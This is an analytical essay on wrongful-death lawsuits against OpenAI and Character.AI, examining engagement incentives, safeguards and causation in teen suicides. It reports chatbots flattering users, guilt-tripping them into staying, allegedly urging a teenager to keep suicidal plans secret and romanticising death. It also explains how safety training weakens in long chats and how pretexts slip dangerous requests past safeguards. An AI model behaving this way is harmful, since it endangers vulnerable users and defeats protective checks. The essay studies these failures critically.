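The design claim is about intent, so to prove it the plaintiffs would need memos or test results showing that staff adopted or kept a feature because it lengthened use. Showing that the feature lengthened use would not be enough, because useful features do that too.

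Testing the claim that a chatbot was trained for engagement requires records of what its engineers rewarded. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) notes that the makers of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot popular in China, explicitly optimised it for engagement. Nothing so direct is publicly known about ChatGPT or Character.AI. A company can also get a similar result without training on usage, by building several versions of a model and releasing the one that brings the most people back.

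### Features that could lengthen use

Garcia's Senate testimony and the Center for Humane Technology's *Key Takeaways* (2025) blame much the same features as the ChatGPT plaintiffs do: memory, follow-up questions, humanlike warmth and, except in the Center's account, constant availability. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Center worked with the lawyers for both Garcia and the Raines. The two families even say in almost the same words that emotional dependence means market dominance.

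*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, by Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), gives better evidence on how the features affect teenagers. The researchers collected 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities, searched them for signs of attachment and overuse, and used a language model to pick out posts that seemed to come from 13- to 17-year-olds. They then sorted 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts into 53 topics. The study shows how young users explain their attachment, but it cannot show how common dependence is, because the search favoured posts about dependence and nobody verified the writers' ages.

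Memory saves users from explaining themselves again, and the more a chatbot has stored, the more they lose by leaving. Some of the Reddit users kept reminding characters of details they had forgotten, or copied old conversations into new accounts. One thought that a character rebuilt on another service would not feel like the same companion. But memory could also have helped to protect Adam. According to the amended complaint, ChatGPT's memory recorded that he had called it his "primary lifeline". The Center suggests that companies use memory to recognise when someone is in crisis.

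A follow-up question invites another reply, so the conversation has no obvious place to stop. When the subject is distress, each answer also reveals more, until the user has told the chatbot things that no friend or parent has heard. The Raines allege that in late 2024, when Adam wrote that he felt no happiness, ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and asked whether he wanted to explore his feelings. A counsellor might well ask the same thing, but a counselling session ends after an hour or so, and the counsellor can call someone for help.

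A chatbot's humanlike warmth can make users feel unkind for leaving. Some Reddit users described characters that acted upset when the users said they would be away. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing the chatbot was not real. This suggests that a notice saying "this is not a person" would not be enough to prevent dependence.

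Constant availability is the hardest feature to call a deliberate trick, since almost every website is available all night. It matters more for a chatbot, which can stand in for a friend who is asleep. Teenagers in the Reddit study valued getting comfort without waiting for an appointment or a parent's permission, and one said that practising on a chatbot had given them the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. Others said they had given up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of research on AI safety for young people, reports similar accounts, including failed attempts to stop. Knox and colleagues add that a relationship with a chatbot has no natural end, though they present their explanation of how such traits cause harm as hypotheses for others to test.

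The Center argues that companies could have made other choices, such as turning off humanlike behavior by default and limiting daily use. This shows alternatives existed, but not why the companies didn't adopt them.

### What Character.AI's founder said

Garcia's evidence of intent came from podcast interviews that Noam Shazeer gave in 2023. She told the Senate he had boasted that Character.AI was meant to "replace your mom", not Google. She also quoted him as wanting to "let people use it however they want" and to "build this thing and launch as fast as we can".

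These remarks are good evidence of haste and of a willingness to let the product take an intimate place in people's lives. They are little evidence of a pursuit of engagement, because Shazeer doesn't talk in any of them about keeping users on the app for longer. Garcia also cited public reports that users spent more than two hours a day on average with the app's characters. This fits the design claim, but it also fits an app that people enjoyed.

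### Goodbyes on companion apps

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), the most direct test of companion apps, examined what they do when a user tries to leave. Julian De Freitas, who teaches at Harvard Business School, is not the Daniel De Freitas who co-founded Character.AI.

The researchers audited six apps, running 200 conversations on each. A language model played the user, exchanged four rounds of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two people classified the companion's reply. They counted it as manipulative if, for example, it suggested the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something the user would miss, ignored the goodbye or claimed to be hurt.

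| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five apps averaged 37.4%. These replies came after only four exchanges, so they were not a reaction to a long relationship.

The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people chatting, using 1,161 American adults. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, said goodbye, and received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. After the polite farewell, people sent 0.23 more messages on average and stayed 16 seconds. After the reply "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.6 messages and stayed 98 seconds. The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times more messages is accurate, but the baseline is less than one message per person. People stayed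 out of curiosity or, after the more forceful replies, to object. They did not report enjoying the conversation more. In a later experiment with 1,160 people, the reply that aroused curiosity worked equally well after five minutes of chatting and after fifteen.

Another experiment suggests why a company might be tempted to use the curiosity hook. When 1,137 people read the replies, the possessive ones made them more inclined to abandon the app and to criticise it to others, but the curiosity hook had neither effect.

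The study shows that certain replies delay people from leaving, but not that anyone at the companies wrote the replies for that purpose. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from training, developers' instructions or some side effect, and whether the designers know how common they are. On Character.AI the researchers used popular characters, and a character described as a jealous boyfriend will probably object when the user leaves. They also tested adults over a few minutes, and leave the effects on adolescents and over long periods to further research.

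### How OpenAI chose its updates

The evidence about ChatGPT is different because it includes accounts from inside the company. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the newspaper that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used it, which was controversial among staff. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure.

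That month, engineers prepared many new versions of GPT-4o and tested the best few on some users. Users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return daily, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH too readily prolonged conversations and validated the user. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April, and decided to withdraw it two days later after users complained of flattery. Staff then found that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users had liked.

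This is strong evidence that OpenAI let return visits influence which model it released. It supports the training claim less well, because the faulty training signal was users' approval, not the length of their conversations. HH also can't explain Adam Raine's death, because he died two weeks before it came out. He could have used a late-March update that Sam Altman later also described as too sycophantic, but the events his parents allege began months earlier.

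For the earlier period, the Raines rely on OpenAI's written instructions for its models. They allege that five days before GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI replaced a rule to refuse discussion of self-harm with one telling the model to give users "a space" to "feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". They say OpenAI made the change to increase engagement. But a company might write the same instruction because it worried that a blunt refusal would hurt a person in distress, so the parents will need internal documents showing OpenAI's reasons. The Raines also allege that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April, after OpenAI loosened the rules further in February. His crisis was deepening over the same months, which could explain some or all of the rise.

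OpenAI denies that it tries to hold people's attention. Its post *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three weeks before the Raines sued, says that OpenAI cares more about whether users accomplish what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that "less time in the product is a sign it worked". The post also says that OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

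The denial is therefore compatible with the reporting, since OpenAI may well aim for frequent sessions without aiming for long ones. But a measure of daily return counts a student who asks one chemistry question a day and a boy in despair who talks to the chatbot for four hours a day as equal successes. OpenAI can't use that measure on its own to determine which kind of use it is encouraging.

OpenAI had some warning that heavy use might be harmful. In late 2024 its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. The study could not establish that heavy use caused these outcomes, since unhappy people may use ChatGPT more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers considered prompting people in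 very long sessions to take a break, but that some colleagues thought the study was too small and the idea lapsed for months. OpenAI introduced break reminders on the day it published its denial. In October 2025, after a safer model had proved less popular, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and circulated a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Would a non-profit's chatbot behave differently?

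If the engagement incentive is the root cause, a chatbot made by an organisation with nothing to sell should be safer. Flourish, the only app in the Harvard audit with no manipulative goodbyes, is consistent with this. It is a public benefit corporation, a company that commits itself to a social purpose, and it sold no paid extras at the time. But Flourish is only one app, and it also differs from the others in being a wellness app built around a single supportive companion, so the comparison can't separate the effect of its business model from the effect of its subject.

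Suppose a charity with no ads, subscriptions or investors trains a general chatbot on users' ratings. If users like flattery and sympathetic questions, the training will produce more of both, and conversations will probably grow longer even though nobody wanted them to. Knox and colleagues compare serving people's immediate wishes to giving a cigarette to a smoker who is trying to quit. A charity can make that mistake as easily as a company. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and a non-profit parent still governed it when it released GPT-4o.

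The charity would, however, have less reason to keep a feature once its staff had noticed the danger. OpenAI's tone team objected to HH before its release, but the company released it anyway because its usage figures were better. A charity might also care about its user numbers, especially if donors did, but it would not have a valuation of hundreds of billions of dollars to defend against Google. The commercial motive therefore explains OpenAI's decision to release HH better than it explains how HH came to flatter people.

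## The developers' answer: misuse and weakened safeguards

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said publicly that ChatGPT's safeguards for people in crisis can become less reliable in long conversations. But in its answer to the lawsuit, filed on 25 November, the company blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT and denied that the program had caused his death.

### The answer in court

OpenAI's lawyers called the death a tragedy but wrote that a full reading of Adam's chats showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). They said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he first used it.

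They also argued that any harm came at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' conduct. OpenAI's terms of use prohibit asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm and require users to agree not to rely on its output as their only source of factual information.

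The reliance clause fits the case poorly because it protects OpenAI when a user acts on a wrong answer, whereas the Raines complain that ChatGPT gave their son information he could use. The ban on asking for self-harm advice fits better, but OpenAI's own specification also forbade ChatGPT to give such advice. If the parents' account of the chats is accurate, ChatGPT violated that specification by answering requests that breached Adam's contract. The contract may be weak in any case, since California generally lets minors cancel their contracts.

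In California, misuse defeats a product claim outright only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Lesser misuse can still reduce the damages, because a jury can assign part of the fault to the user. That may be why the lawyers wrote that misuse caused the harm "in whole or in part".

The figure of 100 referrals is difficult to assess without the full transcripts. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the parents had quoted "selective portions" of the chats, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. In December it added that the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed. The parents count 1,275 mentions of suicide in ChatGPT's replies, which makes roughly one referral for every dozen mentions, though a single reply may contain several mentions. The timing of the referrals matters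 more than the total, because a steady rate until April would help OpenAI, while a decline over the months would match the weakness the company had described in August.

### The account for the public

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes the safeguards. Since early 2023 the company had trained its models to withhold instructions for self-harm and to respond with sympathy. It had also trained them to refer people who express suicidal intent to a crisis line. Filters called classifiers also checked ChatGPT's replies and blocked those that broke the rules, with stricter blocking for minors.

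If a user seemed to be planning to hurt someone else, OpenAI sent the conversation to human reviewers, who could alert the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

In the post, OpenAI conceded two weaknesses. As a conversation grows, parts of the model's safety training "may degrade", so ChatGPT might suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide and, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The classifiers also let through some content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was.

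OpenAI can hold both positions without contradicting itself, because the post does not mention Adam and a safeguard could have failed in his chats without causing his death. But the accounts conflict over whether his use was unforeseeable. A user can run into the weakness OpenAI described without tricking ChatGPT, just by continuing to talk, which is an ordinary way to use a chatbot.

The company also wrote that it had learned of the weakness "over time". The Raines treat this as an admission that OpenAI knowingly kept a faulty product on the market. The post gives no date, though, and the important question in Adam's case is what OpenAI knew before April 2025.

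### Why a trained habit can weaken

OpenAI did not explain the mechanism, but the way chatbots work suggests several. When a new user writes that he wants to die, the message resembles the model's training examples, and the model is very likely to refer him to a crisis line. After hundreds of messages, most of the text the model works from is the conversation itself, including its private jokes and established tone. If the model's earlier replies have gone along with the user's despair, the next one is more likely to do so too. Long conversations are also expensive to produce and judge, so developers have fewer of them to train on.

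In a very long chat, the model may also lose the oldest messages because they no longer fit in its context window, including one in which the user plainly stated his intentions. A new chat may start without any of the earlier messages. In August 2025, OpenAI was still researching how to make ChatGPT respond properly when a person expresses suicidal intent in one chat and then opens another.

Even a safeguard that did not weaken at all would fail more often for heavy users. If each reply has a chance *q* of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure in *n* replies, treating them as independent, is

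$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

At a constant 1% failure rate, a person who sends one message about suicide has a 1% chance of receiving a bad reply, and a person who sends 100 has a 63% chance of receiving at least one. Better training on long conversations would address safeguards that weaken as a conversation continues. The risk that builds up over many messages needs a different fix, such as a check outside the model that can interrupt the conversation.

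The Raines cite test results that seem to show the effect of conversation length. According to their *First Amended Complaint*, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 suggests that the company had tested GPT-4o with single questions, on which it scored 100% for handling requests for self-harm instructions. The *First Amended Complaint* says the score fell to 73.5% when OpenAI tested the model with conversations of several turns. If the newer test also used harder requests, the drop does not measure the effect of length alone.

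A false pretext causes a different kind of failure. A novelist, a researcher and a person in danger can ask almost the same question, and developers want the chatbot to help the first two. The model cannot verify a user's stated purpose, so a pretext can make a dangerous request look ordinary. The pretext also stays in the conversation and affects how the model responds to later messages.

A developer can make this harder by training the model to weigh the stated purpose against everything else the user has written. It can also train the model to leave out dangerous detail whatever the purpose, since a novel rarely needs it. OpenAI says it took roughly the second approach with GPT-5, so that the model may give a partial or general answer where a specific one would be unsafe.

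### What happened to the flags

Adam's parents allege that OpenAI's system scored every message and uploaded image for self-harm. They say it flagged 377 messages, 181 of them with scores above 50%, but never stopped a conversation. OpenAI's August post may explain why. It describes human review of threats to other people and classifiers that block individual ChatGPT replies, but no procedure for sending a suicidal user's conversation to a human reviewer.

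OpenAI could have combined the scores. If five messages each have an independent 50% chance of showing real danger, the probability that at least one of them does is 97%. Real scores are not independent, because a student writing a play about suicide would set off the filter repeatedly for the same harmless reason. Still, a weekly count that rises over four months, from somebody who also wrote about his own life, is much stronger evidence than any single message.

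The filter also seems to have caught only a small fraction of the self-harm language in Adam's chats. In a summary for the press, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the Raines' lawyers say that by April he was having 300 chats a day and that 17% contained such language. That would be about 50 a day, but in the complaint they put the number of flagged messages at a little over 20 a week. They may have counted differently in the two documents, so the figures may not be comparable.

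The last image Adam sent, a few hours before his mother found him, scored 0% for self-harm risk. This fits OpenAI's admission that its classifiers underestimate severity, and it weakens the parents' claim that the system had every capability it needed. But it does not explain the model's replies. The parents quote one in which ChatGPT acknowledged what Adam was telling it and carried on. The classifier's error and the model's poor response are separate faults that need separate repairs.

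### Whether OpenAI relaxed its rules

On 22 October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had twice removed protections against self-harm from its written rules. Their lawyers said this changed the case from one of reckless indifference to one of intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages, as Ostrovsky (2025) reported in *TIME*. The successive versions of those rules are public, so readers can compare them with the allegation.

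The parents first cite guidelines from July 2022 that they say required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide. The passage they reproduce is narrower, calling for a refusal when a user requests content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. A boy who writes that life seems meaningless is not clearly requesting such content. OpenAI also says it was training its models to respond supportively from early 2023, more than a year before the change that the parents say ended the refusal rule.

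The Model Spec replaced these guidelines in May 2024. Its relevant provisions changed as follows.

| Version | Encouraging or enabling self-harm | Continuing the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Forbidden, by a rule that users cannot override | ChatGPT "should not" change or quit the conversation; a default |
| February 2025 | Forbidden in the same words, by a rule that users cannot override | It "should never" do so; a principle that users can adjust |
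| October 2025 | Forbidden in the same words, with added guidance on indirect signs of danger, delusions and mania | Unchanged |

The parents allege that in May 2024 continued engagement became the "primary directive" and the ban on encouraging self-harm came second. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) puts the ban first, because the ban is a rule, the instruction to stay in the conversation is a default, and rules override defaults. In one example, ChatGPT refuses to describe suicide methods. OpenAI stated in the document that it had not yet used the Spec in its current form, although it had based parts of the text on material already used in training. The Spec's publication five days before GPT-4o's release therefore does not show how OpenAI had trained that model.

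The allegation about February 2025 is weaker still. The lawyers' press summary claims that OpenAI reduced the ban to taking care in risky situations and trying to prevent imminent harm, so that ChatGPT could help as long as death was not immediate. The 12 February version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) still contains the sentence that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm". The wording about imminent harm comes from a neighbouring section. As the parents say, OpenAI moved the ban out of the part on hazardous information and left self-harm off the new list of disallowed content. But the move did not lower the ban's authority, and the parents acknowledge in their amended complaint that the sentence remained.

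The parents have a better case against the instruction never to change or quit the conversation. OpenAI's examples suggest that it wanted to prevent brush-offs, since in one unacceptable reply to a suicidal user the assistant says it doesn't feel comfortable talking about this. In another, the assistant says it is not a therapist and gives the number of a crisis line. In September 2025 a group of clinicians recommended a very similar reply in an open letter, which the parents cite. They wanted ChatGPT to say at once that it is not human, that it cannot provide the support the person needs, and that the person should contact someone they trust or call 988.

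OpenAI evidently thought a bare referral would feel like a rejection, while the clinicians thought a chatbot should hand the person over quickly. Either view might be right for a first message. But a "never" rule makes no exception for a conversation that has gone badly for months, and OpenAI later wrote that its safeguards were less reliable in such conversations.

The parents also object to an instruction to "assume best intentions". In the February version, the section on illegal behavior tells the assistant never to ask users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. The self-harm section does not repeat this, and the parents overstate its scope when they present it as a general command to ignore the evidence of Adam's intent. Yet someone worried about a friend would ask why he wanted to know, and a model that has learned not to ask in one kind of risky conversation could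 easily fail to ask in another.

The lawyers' summary also links the February revision to Adam's decline. By its count, the share of his chats containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% in January to 11% in March and 17% in April. His worsening crisis could explain this rise, as it could his growing use of ChatGPT. OpenAI could check whether ChatGPT's conversations with other at-risk users also changed after 12 February, and the parents could ask for that data.

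On 27 October, five days after the parents amended their complaint, OpenAI extended the self-harm rule in its *Model Spec* (2025) to require the same protective response when the context strongly suggests danger, even if the user has not mentioned suicide. In December the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17, described in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). These put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals and call for extra care with requests to keep unsafe behavior secret, which bears on the Raines' allegation that ChatGPT urged Adam to be secretive. In August 2026 the company revised the Spec again to clarify which kinds of relationship between its models and teenagers are appropriate, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

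### Foreseeable use and Character.AI's disclaimers

The family's lawyers replied to OpenAI's court answer that the company had ignored the changes to the Model Spec and had "no explanation for the last hours of Adam’s life", as quoted in Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. Their best evidence of foreseeability is OpenAI's own documents. The Model Spec of May 2024 includes a sample message from a user who says he might kill himself, followed by a model reply, so OpenAI can hardly say that it did not expect such messages. The ban on seeking self-harm advice in its terms of use also suggests that it expected some people to ask.

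The lawyers also cite Sam Altman's estimate that 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide before taking their own lives. Altman gave that figure in an interview after the Raines sued, so it is poor evidence of what the company knew while Adam was alive. OpenAI can still argue that it foresaw conversations about suicide in general but not a user who returned to the subject for months. Its admission that safeguards can weaken in long conversations makes that argument harder.

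Character.AI relied more on telling users that its characters were fictional, with a notice in its chats that everything the characters said was made up. On the day Garcia sued, the company expressed its condolences and announced further measures, including a clearer reminder that the character was not a real person and a notification after an hour of use. It had also recently added a pop-up that directed users to a suicide prevention line when they typed certain phrases.

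A disclaimer can correct the false belief that a character is real, but Garcia's complaint was as much about attachment as about belief, and the Reddit study suggests that disclaimers do little against attachment. If the characters insisted they were real, as she alleged, they also contradicted the app's own disclaimer. Her lawyers argued that the design made a teenager's dependence on such characters foreseeable, and Judge Conway let the claim proceed.

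### Tests in simulated crises

OpenAI tests its models on conversations about suicide, psychosis and emotional dependence, and grades the replies against its own definitions of good behavior. In October 2025 it published results for an updated GPT-5. Replies about suicide met the standard 91% of the time, up from 77%, according to the technology news site The Decoder. For emotional dependence, the rate rose from 50% to 97%. Outside experts reviewed more than 1,800 replies and judged that GPT-5 gave 39 to 52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o, the model Adam had used. OpenAI reported that the updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations.

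OpenAI estimated that its replies on a range of mental health subjects now fell short of the desired behavior 65 to 80% less often. It drew on real traffic and grading by independent clinicians as well as the simulated conversations. The rise from 77 to 91% on the test of suicide-related conversations means that failures fell from 23 to 9 in every hundred. That is a considerable improvement, but a person in crisis may exchange hundreds of messages with the program.

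The scores measure how well the model follows OpenAI's rules, and the Raines dispute one of those rules. If the graders use the Model Spec's standard, a reply that kindly continues a conversation about suicide can pass, while the immediate handover the clinicians recommended could fail. Researchers would have to track what users did after the conversation to find out which approach protects people better.

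OpenAI's later work has focused on long conversations. After the California court coordinated the ChatGPT cases in February 2026, OpenAI announced new evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. In May, its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described updates that help ChatGPT recognise danger from "subtle or evolving cues" over time.

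## Whether a chatbot can be said to cause a suicide

Even if ChatGPT's safeguards failed Adam Raine, his parents still have to show that the failure caused his death, which OpenAI denies. People in this dispute use "cause" in at least four senses, and evidence that settles the question in one sense can leave it open in another.

### Four meanings of "cause"

A chatbot is a *but-for cause* of a death if the death would not have happened without it. In a design defect case, the jury has to imagine what would have happened if the same app had been built to the safer design the plaintiffs propose, not what would have happened in a world without chatbots. The Raines would have to show what Adam would probably have done if ChatGPT had ended the conversations or alerted somebody. He might have told his parents or opened another app.

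California juries normally ask whether something was a *substantial factor* in causing the harm. The state's standard jury instructions define this as a factor that a reasonable person would think contributed more than trivially to the harm. It doesn't have to be the only cause. In most cases the instructions also exclude conduct if the same harm would have happened without it, so the but-for test still applies. The plaintiff has to show that the conduct was more likely than not a substantial factor.

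A chatbot *raises the risk* if suicide is more common among its users than it would have been if the same people had not used it. This is a claim about a group, and it can be true even if nobody can tell which deaths would not have happened otherwise.

Finally, a company may have *failed to prevent* a death it could have stopped. The law usually doesn't hold a company liable for this unless it had a duty to act. Judge Conway found such a duty in Garcia's case under Florida law. A duty may be harder to establish in California, where the state Supreme Court held in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. But the pastors had not designed and sold a product, and the Raines allege that ChatGPT did much more than stay silent.

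| Party | What it argues | Sense of cause it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Families | The design led to this death | Substantial factor; failure to prevent can be part of the story |
| OpenAI in court | The death had other causes | ChatGPT was not a substantial factor |
| State attorneys general | The company misled the public about safety | Usually none, since deception does not depend on a death |
| Child-safety advocates | Minors need limits on use | Raised risk |
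| Alignment researchers | Training produced behavior nobody wanted | None for the behavior; raised risk for the danger |
| Sceptics | The alarm exceeds the evidence | No demonstrated rise in risk |

### Several causes in one death

Psychologists who study suicide rarely look for a single cause. According to the influential interpersonal theory of suicide, people come to want to die when they feel cut off from others and feel that they are a burden. They become likely to act only if they have also lost some of the ordinary fear of death. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026), a research review, describes how a chatbot could affect each part. The chatbot could take the place of friends, make a teenager less likely to ask for help, and make suicidal thoughts seem normal through repetition. Researchers have yet to confirm these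 proposed mechanisms.

The theory also helps explain why people in distress choose a chatbot. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. The most common reason for choosing it over a person, given by 62.4%, was not wanting to burden or worry anyone. Talking to a program may relieve that feeling for a while, but the person may never find out that a friend would have been glad to help.

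In law, the existence of other causes does not by itself clear a defendant. Several factors can be substantial at once, and a California jury can divide the fault among them. A company also cannot escape liability just because a less vulnerable user would not have been harmed. But the more causes there were, the harder it is for a family to show that the death would not have happened without the chatbot.

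Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the causal link between a defendant's negligence and the death. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court kept that rule for negligence, except where the defendant's conduct had left the victim unable to control the suicidal impulse. It dropped the rule where the defendant had meant to cause serious distress. This gives the Raines another reason to allege intentional misconduct, although intending to keep users talking is different from intending to distress them.

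### Adam Raine and Mathias Habib

OpenAI relies on Adam's statement that he had suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT. If his messages confirm this, ChatGPT did not give him the idea of suicide. But most people who have such thoughts do not die by suicide, and Adam had lived with his for years. Something changed between the autumn of 2024 and April 2025. His growing use of ChatGPT in those months could be a cause of the change or a result of it.

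The parents' best evidence on causation is specific messages, above all those in which they say ChatGPT urged Adam to hide his intentions from them. A jury that believed he would otherwise have spoken to his mother could find that the chatbot was a but-for cause, without needing a general theory about chatbots and teenagers. Public health research gives this argument some support, since many suicidal crises pass and delay saves lives. OpenAI's best reply is that ChatGPT referred him to crisis resources, which suggests that he repeatedly turned down one source of help. Those referrals show less about what he would have done if the program had ended the conversation, or if somebody had called his parents.

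Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old, died in April 2026. Tech Justice Law, which represents his family, describes him as a healthy boy at the top of his class with "no history of mental health issues". It says a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death.

Mathias had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. According to Focal News, his family claims in the lawsuit that the conversations changed after he mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius. The family alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, introduced dark ideas he had not asked about and romanticised death. In late March 2026, they say, he asked it whether he should kill himself, and it neither ended the conversation nor alerted the emergency services. They also allege that on 22 April it helped him schedule social media posts to appear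 after his death.

Mathias's father counted 32 uses of the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" in three sessions. KQED describes a painting by Mathias with a message on the back about a flourishing mind that suffers among people. The language of the chats seems to have entered his thinking, though he could have come across the same ideas in the book.

The alleged order of events supports this family's case more than the Raines', because the philosophical conversations came before the suicidal questions. The lack of a known history is weaker evidence than it sounds, since the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported in 2018 that more than half of the people who died by suicide across 27 states had no known mental health condition. Teenagers hide distress, and Mathias's father says the family was not worried. A boy who was already troubled might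 also have steered the conversations toward suffering. The full logs would show who raised each subject first.

If the family's account is accurate, ChatGPT failed Mathias several months after OpenAI announced its improved safeguards and its principles for teenagers, so OpenAI could not argue that it had already solved the problem.

### How many users are at risk

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first figure comes to over a million people a week (Dataconomy, 2025).

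OpenAI warned that these estimates might change significantly as its methods improved, and that its detection produces some false alarms. Even a perfect count would show how many people in danger write to ChatGPT, but not whether ChatGPT had put them in danger.

The worldwide suicide rate is about 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT had no effect whatever, and its users died at that rate, the expected number of suicides among them would be

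$$800{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{9}{100{,}000} = 72{,}000 \text{ a year}$$

or nearly 1,400 a week. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, put the worldwide total at 720,000 to 800,000 a year, so ChatGPT's users would account for roughly a tenth of it. Sam Altman's figure of 1,500 people a week, which the Raines' lawyers cite, seems to come from the same kind of multiplication and not from a count of actual cases.

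The two numbers also show how hard it is to predict a death. For each user expected to die by suicide in a given week, more than 800 users have a conversation that OpenAI would count as showing signs of planning or intent. A system that treated every such conversation as an emergency would nearly always be responding to someone who was not about to die, although many of them would still need help.

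### A small effect in a large population

If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' suicide risk by 1%, there would be 720 more or fewer deaths a year. Chance alone would not hide this change, because the random variation in a yearly total of 72,000 is only about 270. But the change would be hard to detect, because no public register shows which of the dead had used ChatGPT and suicide rates change for many other reasons.

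The US suicide rate rose 37% between 2000 and 2018, or nearly 2% a year on average, before chatbots of this kind existed. Youth suicides fell 11% below projections after the 988 crisis line opened in 2022, according to a news summary, *Study Shows Youth Suicide Rates Declined After 988 National Hotline Implementation*. The country had about 49,000 suicides in 2023, according to *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026). A 1% effect on that total would be about 490 deaths, and a change in the economy or in access to care could easily have a larger effect.

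OpenAI can't cite steady national suicide totals as proof that ChatGPT is harmless, because hundreds of extra deaths a year would not be noticeable in them. Critics also can't infer harm just because some people who died had talked to ChatGPT about suicide. Even if it had no effect, tens of thousands of its users would be expected to die by suicide, and some of them would have talked to it about suicide.

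Risk figures can bear on an individual case. If a product multiplies the risk in a group by *R*, the share of the group's deaths that it accounts for is

$$\frac{R - 1}{R}$$

At a 1% increase in risk, *R* is 1.01 and the share of deaths attributable to the chatbot is about 1%, far below "more likely than not". The share exceeds one half only when the risk more than doubles, and some American courts have asked for evidence of a doubling when plaintiffs relied on statistics alone. But a small average increase may include a strong effect on a few people. If all 720 extra deaths fell in a group that would otherwise have had 500, the risk in that group would have more than doubled, and the chatbot would account for 59% of the group's deaths. The families also have the transcripts, which are evidence about one person rather than an average.

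A small overall effect could also be the sum of larger effects in opposite directions. If ChatGPT prevented 2,000 suicides a year and contributed to 2,720, the net increase would again be 720. A wrongful-death suit concerns one person, and the company gets no credit for lives its product may have saved elsewhere, except where a jury weighs the design's benefits against its risks.

### What the studies have found

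Most research on the subject measures depression or loneliness, which are related to suicide but far more common. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 20,847 people in spring 2025. About 10% used AI every day, and their odds of at least moderate depression were about 30% higher than other people's. The link held for personal use but not for use at work or school. Among people aged 18 to 24, the group closest in age to Adam and Mathias, it was not statistically significant. Each person was surveyed only once, so the researchers say the results fit AI use causing depression, depression leading to AI use, or neither.

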